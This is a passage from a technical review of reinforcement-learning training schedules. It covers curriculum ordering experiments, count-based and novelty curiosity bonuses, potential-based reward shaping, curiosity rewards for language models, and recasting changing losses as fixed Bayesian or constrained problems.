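| Gemma 4B | GSM8K | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 4B | MATH | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama 8B | MATH | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that the best direction depends on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty. But each test used 512 problems, so the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about two points. Many of the gaps are within that range. The 10.5-point gap for Llama on GSM8K is larger, but it is one of the largest among many comparisons, and such gaps tend to shrink in repeat experiments.

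Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, measured how much the effects of order shrink when experiments are repeated. Their 761 fine-tuning runs combined skills such as algebra and calculus in different orders and mixtures. The largest effect of order, 6.2 points, looked significant, but two repetitions of the same procedure gave +1.0 and −1.5 points. Searching for the best order makes this problem worse. If six orders are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best will beat the worst by 2.5 points on average.

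The effect of unequal amounts of data can also be mistaken for an effect of order. The original set had 962 algebra examples and 622 calculus examples, so swapping the order also changed the length of the last stage. When Chen and colleagues cut both to 622, the ranking of the two orders in their analysis reversed.

Mixing the skills did work better than teaching them in separate blocks. It raised the sum of the two accuracies by 4.8 points and did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. About three quarters of the gain was on the skill that came first in the separate blocks, which the model partly forgot while learning the other.

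The order had a different effect when the examples conflicted. Chen and colleagues randomly split one set of problems in half and wrote the answers as numerals in one half and words in the other. Mixing the halves instead of training on them in blocks hardly changed how many problems the model solved, but it changed the share of correct answers in one format by 27 percentage points. When both halves used numerals, the change was 0.5 points. Marking the required format in each input removed the effect. Similarly, in the example with A and B, a long mixed run settles at a compromise of 0.5, while a run in blocks ends close to whichever came last. An accuracy score would not show this change, just as it may not show a change in what a trained agent pursues.

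### When success chooses the next task

Reinforcement learning gives order another way to matter. As *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) explains, difficult problems yield so few rewards that training gets no useful gradient from them. GRPO needs both successes and failures in a group of answers. If each of 16 answers succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting both is

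$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

which is 1.6% at p = 0.1%, 15% at p = 1% and over 99.9% at p = 50%. The same number of attempts can therefore supply very different amounts of training, depending on when they take place. Matching the number of attempts at each task does not match the amount of learning from it.

For this reason Yang and colleagues classify curricula as a method of exploration, alongside entropy bonuses. Many schedulers choose tasks according to the policy's current success, as in the terminal environments and robot terrains described earlier. Suppose a scheduler samples each task in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on that task. This weight is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. If success is 50% on an easy task and 1% on a hard one, the easy task gets 96% of the attempts. Once success reaches 95% and 40%, the hard task gets 83%. The rule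 moves from easy tasks to hard ones as the policy improves, without any ranking of difficulty. Unlike a fixed sequence of blocks, it also corrects for forgetting. If success on a mastered task falls from 99% to 80%, the task's weight rises sixteenfold.

Self-paced learning, which Weinshall and Amir trace to Kumar and colleagues in 2010, gives more weight to examples with a low current loss. Shin and Alvarez-Melis describe schedulers that favour the tasks on which the learner is improving fastest. Under any of these rules, two runs with different random seeds can follow different curricula, because early luck changes which tasks come next.

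This feedback makes the effect of order hard to isolate. Jia and colleagues avoided adaptive curricula because such curricula mix the effect of order with other changes in training. An experimenter could record the tasks that a scheduler chose, then train a new policy on the same list in random order. Both policies would then attempt each task the same number of times, though this would still not equalize how much they learn from those attempts.

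Experiments with a fixed order give conflicting results. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) reports an ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned mathematics from problems broken into subproblems. Easy-to-hard training beat random order by 9.4 points. The gain was 16 points on the hardest problems and 1 point on the easiest. Hard-to-easy training did worst.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from ordering training problems from easy to hard. Six models were trained on arithmetic and logic puzzles with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the same number of updates for each ordering, and tested on harder puzzles than any in training. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 3% to 27% with random sampling and to 28% with an easy-to-hard curriculum.

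Starting ability may explain part of the disagreement. On the other arithmetic task in Mordig and colleagues' experiments, the same small model started out solving 4% of the hardest training problems. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts would include a success about half the time, so random sampling would already provide a usable signal. A curriculum can help more when success on the target task starts near zero.

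Ending on hard tasks can also erase earlier gains. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to logic tasks in three blocks, ordered from easy to hard or from hard to easy. Each order favoured the tasks that came last, and neither did as well overall as uniform mixing. Replaying earlier examples as an extra 20% of the data helped most on the easier tasks.

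A curriculum's success may also depend more on its tasks than on their order. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compares a generated curriculum of six environments with 30 random sequences of the same length. Agents reached 100% success with the generated curriculum at every training budget. With random sequences, they reached 10% on the shorter budget and 63% on the longer one. Sorting the random sequences by complexity raised success on the shorter budget only from 10% to 13%, so most of the generated curriculum's advantage at that budget came from its choice of environments.

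## Does a fading curiosity reward change the task?

A curriculum changes which tasks a policy practises, while a curiosity reward keeps the same tasks and adds reward for novelty. Most curiosity rewards fade with familiarity, so the task reward should eventually dominate. However, some never disappear, and removing a curiosity reward can make a policy worse at the task.

### The count-based bonus

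For a visit to a state s, the standard count-based bonus is

$$b(s) = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where N(s) is the number of visits so far, including this one, and η is the size of the first payment. With η = 1, the hundredth visit pays 0.1 and the ten-thousandth pays 0.01. Yet the total keeps growing:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \;\approx\; 2\sqrt N - 1.46$$

The total bonus reaches 18.6 after 100 visits and about 198.5 after 10,000, and it has no upper limit. If the task gives a reward of 0.01 per step and the policy stays in one state, the bonus for a single visit falls to the task reward at the 10,000th visit, but the total bonus remains larger than the total task reward for about 40,000 visits.

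The square root appears because the average of N noisy rewards typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√N. Adding a margin of that size to the average gives an optimistic estimate. A learner that acts on optimistic estimates either finds something good or soon learns that the estimate was wrong. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) traces the bonus to earlier algorithms such as MBIE-EB (2008), which used it to guarantee this optimism.

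For example, suppose option A has averaged 0.50 over 10,000 tries and option B has averaged 0.40 over four. With η = 1, the optimistic estimates are 0.51 and 0.90, so the learner tries B. If B's average stays at 0.40, the learner returns to A once B has had 83 tries. The bonus makes the learner test B further without changing which option it settles on.

The same can be true of whole policies. If every state has been visited at least N times, the bonuses in an episode of T steps add up to at most Tη/√N. Suppose the best policy earns at least Δ more task reward per episode than any worse deterministic policy. Once N exceeds (Tη/Δ)², the bonus can no longer make one of those worse policies look best. With T = 100, η = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, this takes more than 100 visits to every state. If two routes earn exactly the same task reward, the bonus favours the less-visited one, so the preference keeps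 switching. An annealed entropy bonus, by contrast, can leave a lasting preference between equally good routes.

This argument needs every state to become familiar, which seldom happens outside small problems.

### Novelty without exact counts

A robot's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so exact counts would stay at 1 and the bonus would never fade. Bellemare and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2016, the pseudo-count, which Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe. A predictive model gives an observation probability ρ before learning from it and ρ′ afterwards. If the model worked like a table of counts, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total count. Solving for N gives

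$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the probability rises from 10% to 19%, the pseudo-count is 0.9. If it rises only to 10.1%, the pseudo-count is about 90, because one more sighting hardly changed the model.

Other methods train a second network to predict the next observation and use the size of its error as the bonus. Random network distillation (RND) also uses this error, but its second network predicts the output of a third network whose random parameters never change. The second network trains on every observation in the run, so its error is small on familiar observations and usually larger on new ones.

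How fast these bonuses fade depends on how fast the predictor learns. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) notes that engineers must carefully calibrate the speed of fading against how fast the policy learns. If the bonus disappears before the policy has found the task reward, only undirected random exploration remains.

### Novelty that restarts each episode

*Never Give Up* avoids this problem by combining two kinds of novelty. Lifelong novelty depends on the whole run and fades as a state becomes familiar. Episodic novelty depends only on the current episode, so a state that the policy has visited thousands of times counts as new again when the next episode begins. The combined reward is

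$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{episode}}}} \times \min\{\max\{\alpha,\,1\},\,5\}$$

The first factor is a count-based bonus whose counts reset every episode. The second is a lifelong factor, α, based on the RND error. An observation whose error is two standard deviations above the running average has α = 3, which triples the reward. Over training, α settles at 1, which leaves the episodic reward unchanged. Visiting 25 different states in an episode then gives a total reward of 25, while visiting one state 25 times gives only 8.6, and these totals do not shrink with further training.

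A policy trained on this reward would therefore always be partly driven by novelty. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues deal with this by training a family of policies in one network, each with its own weight β on the intrinsic reward. The policy with β = 0 learns only from the task reward, while the exploring policies supply it with experience and help train the shared parameters. A user who wants only the task done can run that policy. Its objective never changes, so the method replaces a schedule over time with several objectives trained at the same time.

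The method doubled the base agent's performance on the hardest exploration games in a standard Atari collection. In *Pitfall!*, it averaged 8,400 points and was the first algorithm to score above zero without human demonstrations or hand-designed features.

### Forgotten frontiers and endless noise

A lifelong novelty bonus can cause a failure called detachment. Suppose a maze has two wings, and the policy explores half of the left wing before random choices take it into the right one. By the time it has explored the right wing, the entrance to the left wing is familiar and earns almost no bonus. A planner with a map and exact visit counts would still return to the unexplored half, which carries the full bonus, but a policy that learns only from the rewards it has received may not, because it has never been rewarded there.

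Noise causes the opposite problem, a reward that never fades. Caron and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more data can remove from randomness that it can't. For a fair coin, the best prediction is 0.5 and its squared error is always 0.25, but uncertainty about the coin's bias, measured as a variance, falls to about 0.0025 after 100 tosses. A bonus for prediction error therefore keeps rewarding the policy for watching coins, or a screen showing random images, which is why this failure is usually called the noisy TV problem.

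Exact counts fail in the same way when the noise makes every observation look new. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a maze whose wall sections randomly take one of five colours at every step. Ten sections alone have almost ten million colourings. To avoid this problem, they measure novelty on features that help a network work out which action led from one observation to the next. The wall colours do not help with this, so training does not push the network to represent them.

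Caron and colleagues favour a bonus for information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about how the environment works. They prove that the bonus goes to zero once the learner is sufficiently certain about the environment, even if the environment remains random.

### The alarm example

Viteri and colleagues instead work out exactly which behaviour would maximise each curiosity reward. In their main example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings, and a display of digits and colours that appear with known odds. The policy starts by choosing either inspection or play and cannot switch later. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play keeps the display running but doesn't reveal in advance whether the alarm will ring. The policy can observe the alarm in both modes.

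Inspecting gives a policy strictly more evidence than playing does. Because the odds are known, a policy that inspected could simulate the display's output by rolling dice. A policy that played cannot tell a late alarm from no alarm, however long it has waited, so any rule it uses to guess the answer must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

Yet a count-based bonus favours play. The machine has four possible observations, and the bonus for each shrinks with the square root of its count, so a varied set earns more. For instance, 100 sightings of one observation earn a total of 18.6, while 25 sightings of each of the four earn 34.6. After inspection, almost every observation is the same blank signal, so inspection earns roughly 62 to 64 over 1,000 steps. A policy that plays and keeps the display on its two rarer digit–colour pairs earns about 104 over the same period.

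The result depends on the scoring horizon, the number of steps over which rewards are summed. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspection. Over an infinite horizon, every policy has an infinite total and an average of zero per step, so inspection does not rank above play on either measure. Information gain favours inspection at every finite horizon, but over an infinite one every policy collects the same total of two bits, because endless watching removes all the uncertainty on average.

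These results concern exact maximisers in a constructed problem with no task reward, and training may never find such a maximiser. But they show that a bonus can fade on schedule and still direct exploration to the wrong place. If a later task depended on knowing whether the alarm would ring, a policy that had used its one choice on the display could not find out.

### Rewards that cancel out

Some extra rewards provably leave the best policies unchanged, even if they never fade. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential, and let γ be the discount factor. For a move from s to s′, add the reward

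$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem says that the set of optimal policies stays the same. To prove it, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀ to s_N:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) \;=\; \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The term for the final state disappears if the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, or if the engineer sets the final potential to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), shifts every policy's score by the same amount because no action affects the starting state. The same sum from any later state shows that the extra reward does not affect the choice of action there either.

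*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for moving towards a goal. The rider learned to ride in small circles, because it gained reward when approaching the goal and lost none when moving away. If the reward had been based on a potential that rises towards the goal, the loss on the way back would have cancelled the gain on the approach, apart from discounting.

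An ordinary curiosity bonus rewards loops in the same way. A policy that alternates between two states receives a count-based bonus at every step, while a potential-based reward without discounting would add up to zero over each round trip. The bonus also depends on the history of visits, not only on the current move, unless the state includes the visit counts.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested two episodic bonuses that are not potential-based. Policies had to find an invisible path on a grid and remember it after each wrong step sent them back to the start. One bonus, E3B, had the following effect on a policy with a memory architecture called RetNet:

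| Task reward | Success without bonus | Success with E3B |
|---|---|---|
| Only for finishing | 16% | 56% |
| For finishing, with a small charge for wrong steps | 0% | 55% |
| For finishing and for each correct step forward | 75% | 61% |

The bonus helped greatly when the task reward gave little guidance but hurt when the task reward already guided the agent well. In the last setting, it lowered success in four of the five memory architectures. Every run stopped after 20 million steps, so the bonus may have changed the best policy or only slowed learning.

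### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues convert a curiosity reward into a potential-based one by taking it back later. In their first method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the policy collects the bonus F as usual until the last step of the episode. There it receives

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N}\, F_n$$

The negative powers of γ cancel the discounting, so the discounted curiosity rewards over the whole episode sum to exactly zero. At any later point, the curiosity reward still to come is the negative of what the policy has already collected, adjusted for discounting. The next action cannot change that amount, so the curiosity reward does not affect which action is best.

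The proof assumes that episodes end and that the bonus at each step does not depend on actions the policy takes later in the episode. Count-based bonuses and RND meet the second condition, but empowerment, which rewards states where the policy's future actions would have a large effect, generally does not.

Because of this guarantee, the converted bonus favours no action over any other, so it would give no guidance to a learner that knew the exact value of every action. PBIM can therefore speed up exploration only while the learner has not yet learned that the bonus will be cancelled. Forbes and colleagues intend this, and cancel the bonus at the end of the episode partly to make the cancellation hard to learn.

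The method was tested in a small grid world where a policy must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The bonus was episodic and proportional to 1/n for the nth visit to a position, which encouraged stalling. With a discount of 0.995 and a bonus weight of 0.025, a policy that waits one step on a square it has visited once loses at most 0.005 of the goal reward and earns a bonus of 0.0125.

Forbes and colleagues compared PBIM with versions that take the bonus back sooner. All the converted rewards in this table also subtract the average bonus, so that the end of an episode does not look bad in itself:

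| Curiosity reward | Training steps to converge | Average final episode length |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 635 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end (PBIM) | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid on the next step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The agent trained with the ordinary bonus solved the task but took longer than necessary to finish it. PBIM leaves the task's best policies unchanged, yet training with it still ended well short of them. Without the subtraction of the average, the agent trained with PBIM did not learn the task at all.

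In another test, an agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal. Without a bonus, Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values, found the best path after about 500 episodes. With RND, it needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. Forbes and colleagues deliberately slowed the RND predictor. If it had learned faster, the bonus might have faded to zero, restoring the original task without any conversion.

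### When removing the bonus hurts

The conversions worked less well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player must complete long sequences of actions before scoring. Forbes, Wang and colleagues found in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) that agents trained with PBIM never scored a point. PBIM later subtracts the bonuses it gives, and the deduction grows exponentially with the delay. At a discount of 0.99, a bonus of 1 leads to a deduction of 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. Subtracting the bonuses sooner avoided such large deductions but still did worse than ordinary RND.

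Another experiment lowered the weight on the RND bonus linearly to zero by the middle of training. The policy did well at first, but its game score fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. From the halfway point, the policy was trained only on the game score, which was also the measure of success, yet it scored lower than it had with the bonus. Fading out a bonus can therefore make the intended policy optimal again, but training can still fail to find that policy or even lose what it had already learned.

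Their new method, ADOPS, leaves the bonus in place and corrects it only where it would change whether an action looks better or worse than the policy's average. One critic estimates future task reward and another estimates future curiosity reward. Suppose an action is worth 0.2 less than average on the task but 0.5 more in curiosity. Its combined value is 0.3 above average, so ADOPS cuts the bonus by slightly more than 0.3. If an action is at least as good as average on the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep the combined value from falling below average.

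This method works even if episodes never end, and it allows the bonus to depend on later actions. Its proof assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that ends only on stable policies. Roughly, a policy is unstable if changing one action in one state would give a policy that is preferable under any mixture of the two. Value estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases in the correction. With 20 runs of each method, they report a statistically significant advantage over ordinary RND only for this version. It also follows a schedule, but the bonus changes from uncorrected to corrected instead of fading to zero.

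### Curiosity in language models

Curiosity rewards for language models have to measure the novelty of long texts. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried sorting answers into cells by their numerical representations and counting the answers in each cell. Most answers fell into the same few cells or their neighbours, so the counts said little about novelty. They turned to the model's own surprise, B, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of an answer. The reward becomes

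$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \,\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

Here r is the task reward, α scales the surprise, and ω is a weight that can fall during training. The constant κ caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward's magnitude. With κ = 2 and ω = 1, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.5, and a wrong answer worth −1 can rise only to −0.5, so every correct answer still scores above every wrong one. If a model can answer every question correctly, its best policies under the bonus still answer them all correctly, although the bonus changes which correct answers score highest.

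The cap is less effective once GRPO rescales the rewards. In the version that Dai and colleagues describe, the program subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all the answers to a question are correct, but the bonus raises half the scores from 1.00 to 1.01. The rescaled rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers were wrong and half were right. A tiny bonus can therefore produce a full-sized update unless the program leaves out groups in which every answer is correct.

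Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several schedules for ω:

| Schedule for the bonus | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant weight | 48.2% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% |
| Cosine decay | 49.7% |
| High, then an abrupt drop | 50.6% |

The runs with no bonus and with the abrupt drop both ended training on the task reward alone, so the 2.4-point gap between them suggests that the early bonus still had an effect after it was removed. But the differences between schedules are small, and two of the four benchmarks are competitions with only 30 problems each, so the ranking of the schedules is uncertain.

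The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, because it increases the relative penalty for confident mistakes. Under plain GRPO, this difference in confidence was present at first but disappeared during training.

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MERCI, the count-based method mentioned at the start, which estimates counts with coin flips. Each time a state occurs, the program draws 20 random values of +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict them from the state. For a state seen n times, the best prediction is the average of its n draws. The square of that average is 1/n on average, so a state seen once gives 1 and a state seen 100 times gives about 0.01. The square root of this estimate gives the usual count-based bonus without a table of states.

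MERCI then compares each answer's bonus with the others in its group, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation and keeps only the positive values. This removes most of the fading. If every bonus in a group falls to a tenth of its earlier size, the rescaled values don't change, so the most unusual answer gets as large a bonus late in training as it did early on.

MERCI also caps its bonus to protect the task reward. The bonus can raise a positive GRPO score, or move a negative one toward zero, by no more than a fixed fraction of the score, so it cannot change the sign. When the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, their scores are zero and the cap allows no bonus. MERCI therefore cannot help a model find its first correct answer to a question, which was the original purpose of curiosity rewards.

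MERCI did help on questions where the model sometimes succeeds. Over six mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 40.5% to 42.2% when added to GRPO, and from 42.2% to 44.9% when added to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write database queries and tested it on Spider, a set of questions about databases outside its training data. With one answer per question, MERCI raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0%. With 16 attempts per question, the model solved 94.6% of the questions before any reinforcement learning, 82.9% after GRPO, and 85.6% after GRPO with MERCI, so the bonus recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

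## Can a changing loss be rewritten as one fixed problem?

A novelty bonus shrinks as a policy revisits a state, but the formula that turns visit counts into bonuses never changes. Some changing losses may therefore be fixed problems that seem to change only because the policy lacks relevant information, such as the visit counts. A coefficient that a controller adjusts may be part of the method for solving a fixed problem, and a schedule that an engineer picked may serve a fixed goal outside the run. These rewritings need a test, because for any run there is some fixed objective that fits it.

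### An objective that fits every run

Take any training run with objectives J and parameters θ, and score its whole history by

$$U = -\sum_t \big\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t - \lambda_t \nabla J_t(\theta_t)\big\|^2$$

A run that follows its own update rule scores zero, the highest possible score, so every run with a scheduled objective maximises one fixed function of its history, U. But U contains the entire schedule and adds no information beyond the list of updates. The same construction works for coefficients chosen at random or for a stone rolling downhill.

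A rewriting is informative if it correctly predicts a case it was not built from. For example, if a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, we can predict that the heating should run longer when someone opens a window. A record of when the heating ran yesterday is also accurate, but it does not predict this. One can test a rewriting of a training run by changing the size of the rewards, the visit counts or the length of the task, and checking whether the supposed fixed problem correctly predicts the result.

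### Adding the counts to the state

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, illustrate the missing-information idea with a task whose rewards differ between odd and even steps. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 on odd steps and 0 on even steps, while action B does the reverse. A policy without information about whether the step is odd or even averages 0.5 per step, however it divides its choices. Adding a bit to the state that marks the step as odd or even makes the reward a fixed function of state and action. The best policy then alternates between A and B and receives 1 per step.

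A count-based bonus can be made a fixed function of the state in the same way, by adding the table of visit counts to the state. The bonus depends on the counts, and the counts follow a fixed rule, since each visit adds one to the count of the state visited. SOFE, the method of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, gives the policy network this table as a second input. For other bonuses, it supplies the quantities that determine the bonus. For E3B, the episodic bonus mentioned earlier, this is a matrix that summarises the observations of the episode so far.

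Adding visit counts to the input changes what a policy can do. Suppose a hall opens onto ten rooms, a policy makes ten trips from the hall in each episode, and the first visit to each room earns a bonus of 1. A policy whose only input is its current location must use the same probabilities on every trip. Its best choice is to pick each room with equal probability, which reaches 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, different rooms on average. A policy that also receives the counts can go to a new room each time and collect all ten bonuses.

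Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested this in mazes of 32 × 32 cells. Among agents with the same bonus, those that received the counts generally covered more of the map. In a maze where reaching the goal takes 75 coordinated moves, no agent earned any reward without a bonus. Three policy-gradient methods came close to the best possible performance, but only when they had both the bonus and the counts. One of the three had memory and could in principle have learned to count its own visits, but it still benefited from receiving the counts.

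The results were less clear on DeepSea, a grid in which the policy earns a reward of 1 only if it moves right at every step. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE with DeRL, an earlier method that trains separate policies for exploration and for the task. Each method used three learning algorithms, of which DQN learns action values and PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly:

| Average reward by grid width | 10 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
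|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFE with DQN | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| DeRL with DQN | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| SOFE with PPO | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DeRL with PPO | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| SOFE with A2C | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DeRL with A2C | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

On the larger grids, SOFE clearly helped only with DQN. The comparison with DeRL also changes more than the policy's input, because DeRL trains two policies. The maze experiments are better evidence because the bonus stayed the same and only the counts were added to the policy's input.

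Another experiment comes closest to the thermostat test. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave trained agents a false table of counts that marked every cell but one as visited, and the agents headed for the unvisited cell. No parameter changed during this test, so a list of past losses would have given no reason to expect them to go there. The fixed problem does give a reason, because its only remaining bonus is in that cell.

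This success is limited to agents that receive the counts, and does not extend to an ordinary run with a bonus that fades over the whole of training. Suppose a policy can enter one room per episode for two episodes. Room A gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit and 0.71 on the second. Room B gives 0.9 but closes after the first episode. The best plan over both episodes is B and then A, for a total of 1.9. An ordinary run trains on each episode's current bonuses, which favours A both times, for a total of 1.71. Its updates do not account for how a visit reduces the novelty left for later episodes, so they do not maximise the total bonus in the enlarged problem. Adding the counts would not be enough to correct this, because training would also have to add up rewards across episodes.

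For a clock schedule, the same device only reproduces the original sequence of losses. If the state includes the training step, an entropy weight that falls with time becomes a fixed function of the state. But no action can change the step number, and the weight stays the same within an episode, so the enlarged problem splits into a separate problem for each step, each with its original loss.

### Bonuses as the value of information

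A bonus can also stand in for something that a perfect learner would work out for itself. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, set out a fixed problem in which this is possible, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. It starts from a prior, which gives a probability for each environment that the learner might face. The state is the learner's physical situation plus everything it has observed. A learning algorithm is then itself a policy, because it maps histories to actions. Its score is the task reward it collects while learning:

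$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim \text{prior}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The score in each environment M contains no bonus, yet the best policy explores whenever the information is worth the reward given up to get it. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that must decide whether to leave a plant for a nearby bush, which is the better food source 10% of the time. In a version with simpler numbers, machine A always gives a reward of 1. There is a 10% chance that machine B gives 5 on every play, and a 90% chance that it always gives nothing.

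With ten plays, staying with A earns 10. Trying B once and then using the better machine earns 0.5 + 9 × 1.4 = 13.1 on average. The first play of B earns 0.5 less than A on average, but the information adds 0.4 to each of the nine remaining plays, or 3.6 in total. With two plays, trying B earns only 1.9 on average, compared with 2 for staying with A, so the best policy never tries it. A learner that compares only average payoffs would choose correctly if B carried a bonus equal to the value of the information, which is 3.6 with ten plays and 0.4 with two.

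Lidayan and colleagues use this value to explain the noisy TV problem. A bonus for prediction error encourages the learner to watch the screen, even though the information there has no value because it doesn't help the learner earn more reward later.

Solving the Bayesian problem exactly is seldom possible, because the learner would have to plan over every belief it might come to hold. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, replace most of that work with a bonus. Their algorithm plans as if its current beliefs would never change, and adds to the reward for each action

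$$\frac{\beta}{1+n}$$

where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state, including any imaginary tries that the prior contributes. The form of the bonus follows from the shortcut. One more observation can shift the predicted probabilities of the next states by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, which limits how much reward the planner can miss by ignoring what it is about to learn. With β = 2H², where H is the number of steps it plans ahead, the bonus is large enough to cover that loss. Kolter and Ng prove that, with high probability, the algorithm then performs within ε of the Bayesian optimum on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows in proportion to the number of state–action pairs and to H⁶/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor.

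The count-based bonus described earlier falls as 1/√n instead. After 100 tries it is still 10% of its original size, whereas Kolter and Ng's is about 1%. The slower bonus suits a different fixed problem, in which the learner must eventually do nearly as well as the best policy for its actual environment. Kolter and Ng prove that a learner can fail to do this if its bonus falls faster than 1/√n. Suppose one option gives a reward 75% of the time and another always gives a reward slightly smaller than the first option's average. After an unlucky start, the learner may permanently abandon the better option. This can be acceptable in the Bayesian problem, where more trials may lose more reward than they are expected to gain.

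Under the Bayesian reading, a learner should explore less when it has less time left to use what it finds. Kolter and Ng's bonus reflects this because its weight β grows with H². An ordinary novelty bonus with a fixed weight doesn't depend on how much time is left, so it does not solve the Bayesian problem in general. Even Kolter and Ng's best results fell outside their guarantee. On a small test task with H = 6, the theory requires β = 72, but the best value they found was 2.5.

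Other bonuses fit the Bayesian problem because they cancel out. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that ordinary novelty bonuses can change the optimal policy, and lists Lidayan and colleagues' results among the exceptions. Those results extend the potential-based rewards described earlier by letting the potential Φ depend on the learner's whole history, not just its current state.

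Lidayan and colleagues prove that rewards of this form, and no others, are guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged whatever the problem. They also prove that if Φ never falls and has an upper limit, the best policy under the combined reward eventually becomes nearly optimal for the task alone.

In one test, only one of 100 levers gave a reward, and Φ was the number of different levers the agent had tried. Once this number stopped rising, the extra reward stayed constant whichever lever the agent pulled. The agent tried more levers than without the extra reward and still settled on the right one. With a bonus for varied recent choices instead, it kept switching away from the right lever.

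### Coefficients as prices

An entropy weight can change during training even if the engineer's demand stays fixed. Suppose the engineer wants the highest reward from a policy whose entropy is at least H₀:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \quad\text{subject to}\quad H(\pi) \ge H_0$$

The standard method for such problems attaches a price α to the constraint and forms the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi, \alpha) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \alpha\,\big(H(\pi) - H_0\big), \qquad \alpha \ge 0$$

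For any fixed α, the term αH₀ is a constant, so the best policy is the softmax policy π_α at temperature α. Let g(α) be the value of L at that policy. If some policy meets the constraint, g(α) is at least as large as the reward of the best such policy, because that policy's entropy term is zero or positive. The lowest value of g therefore gives the tightest bound. Finding it is the dual problem, and in this case the bound equals the true answer. The slope of g is

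$$g'(\alpha) = H(\pi_\alpha) - H_0$$

Gradient descent on g lowers α when the entropy is above the target and raises it when the entropy is below.

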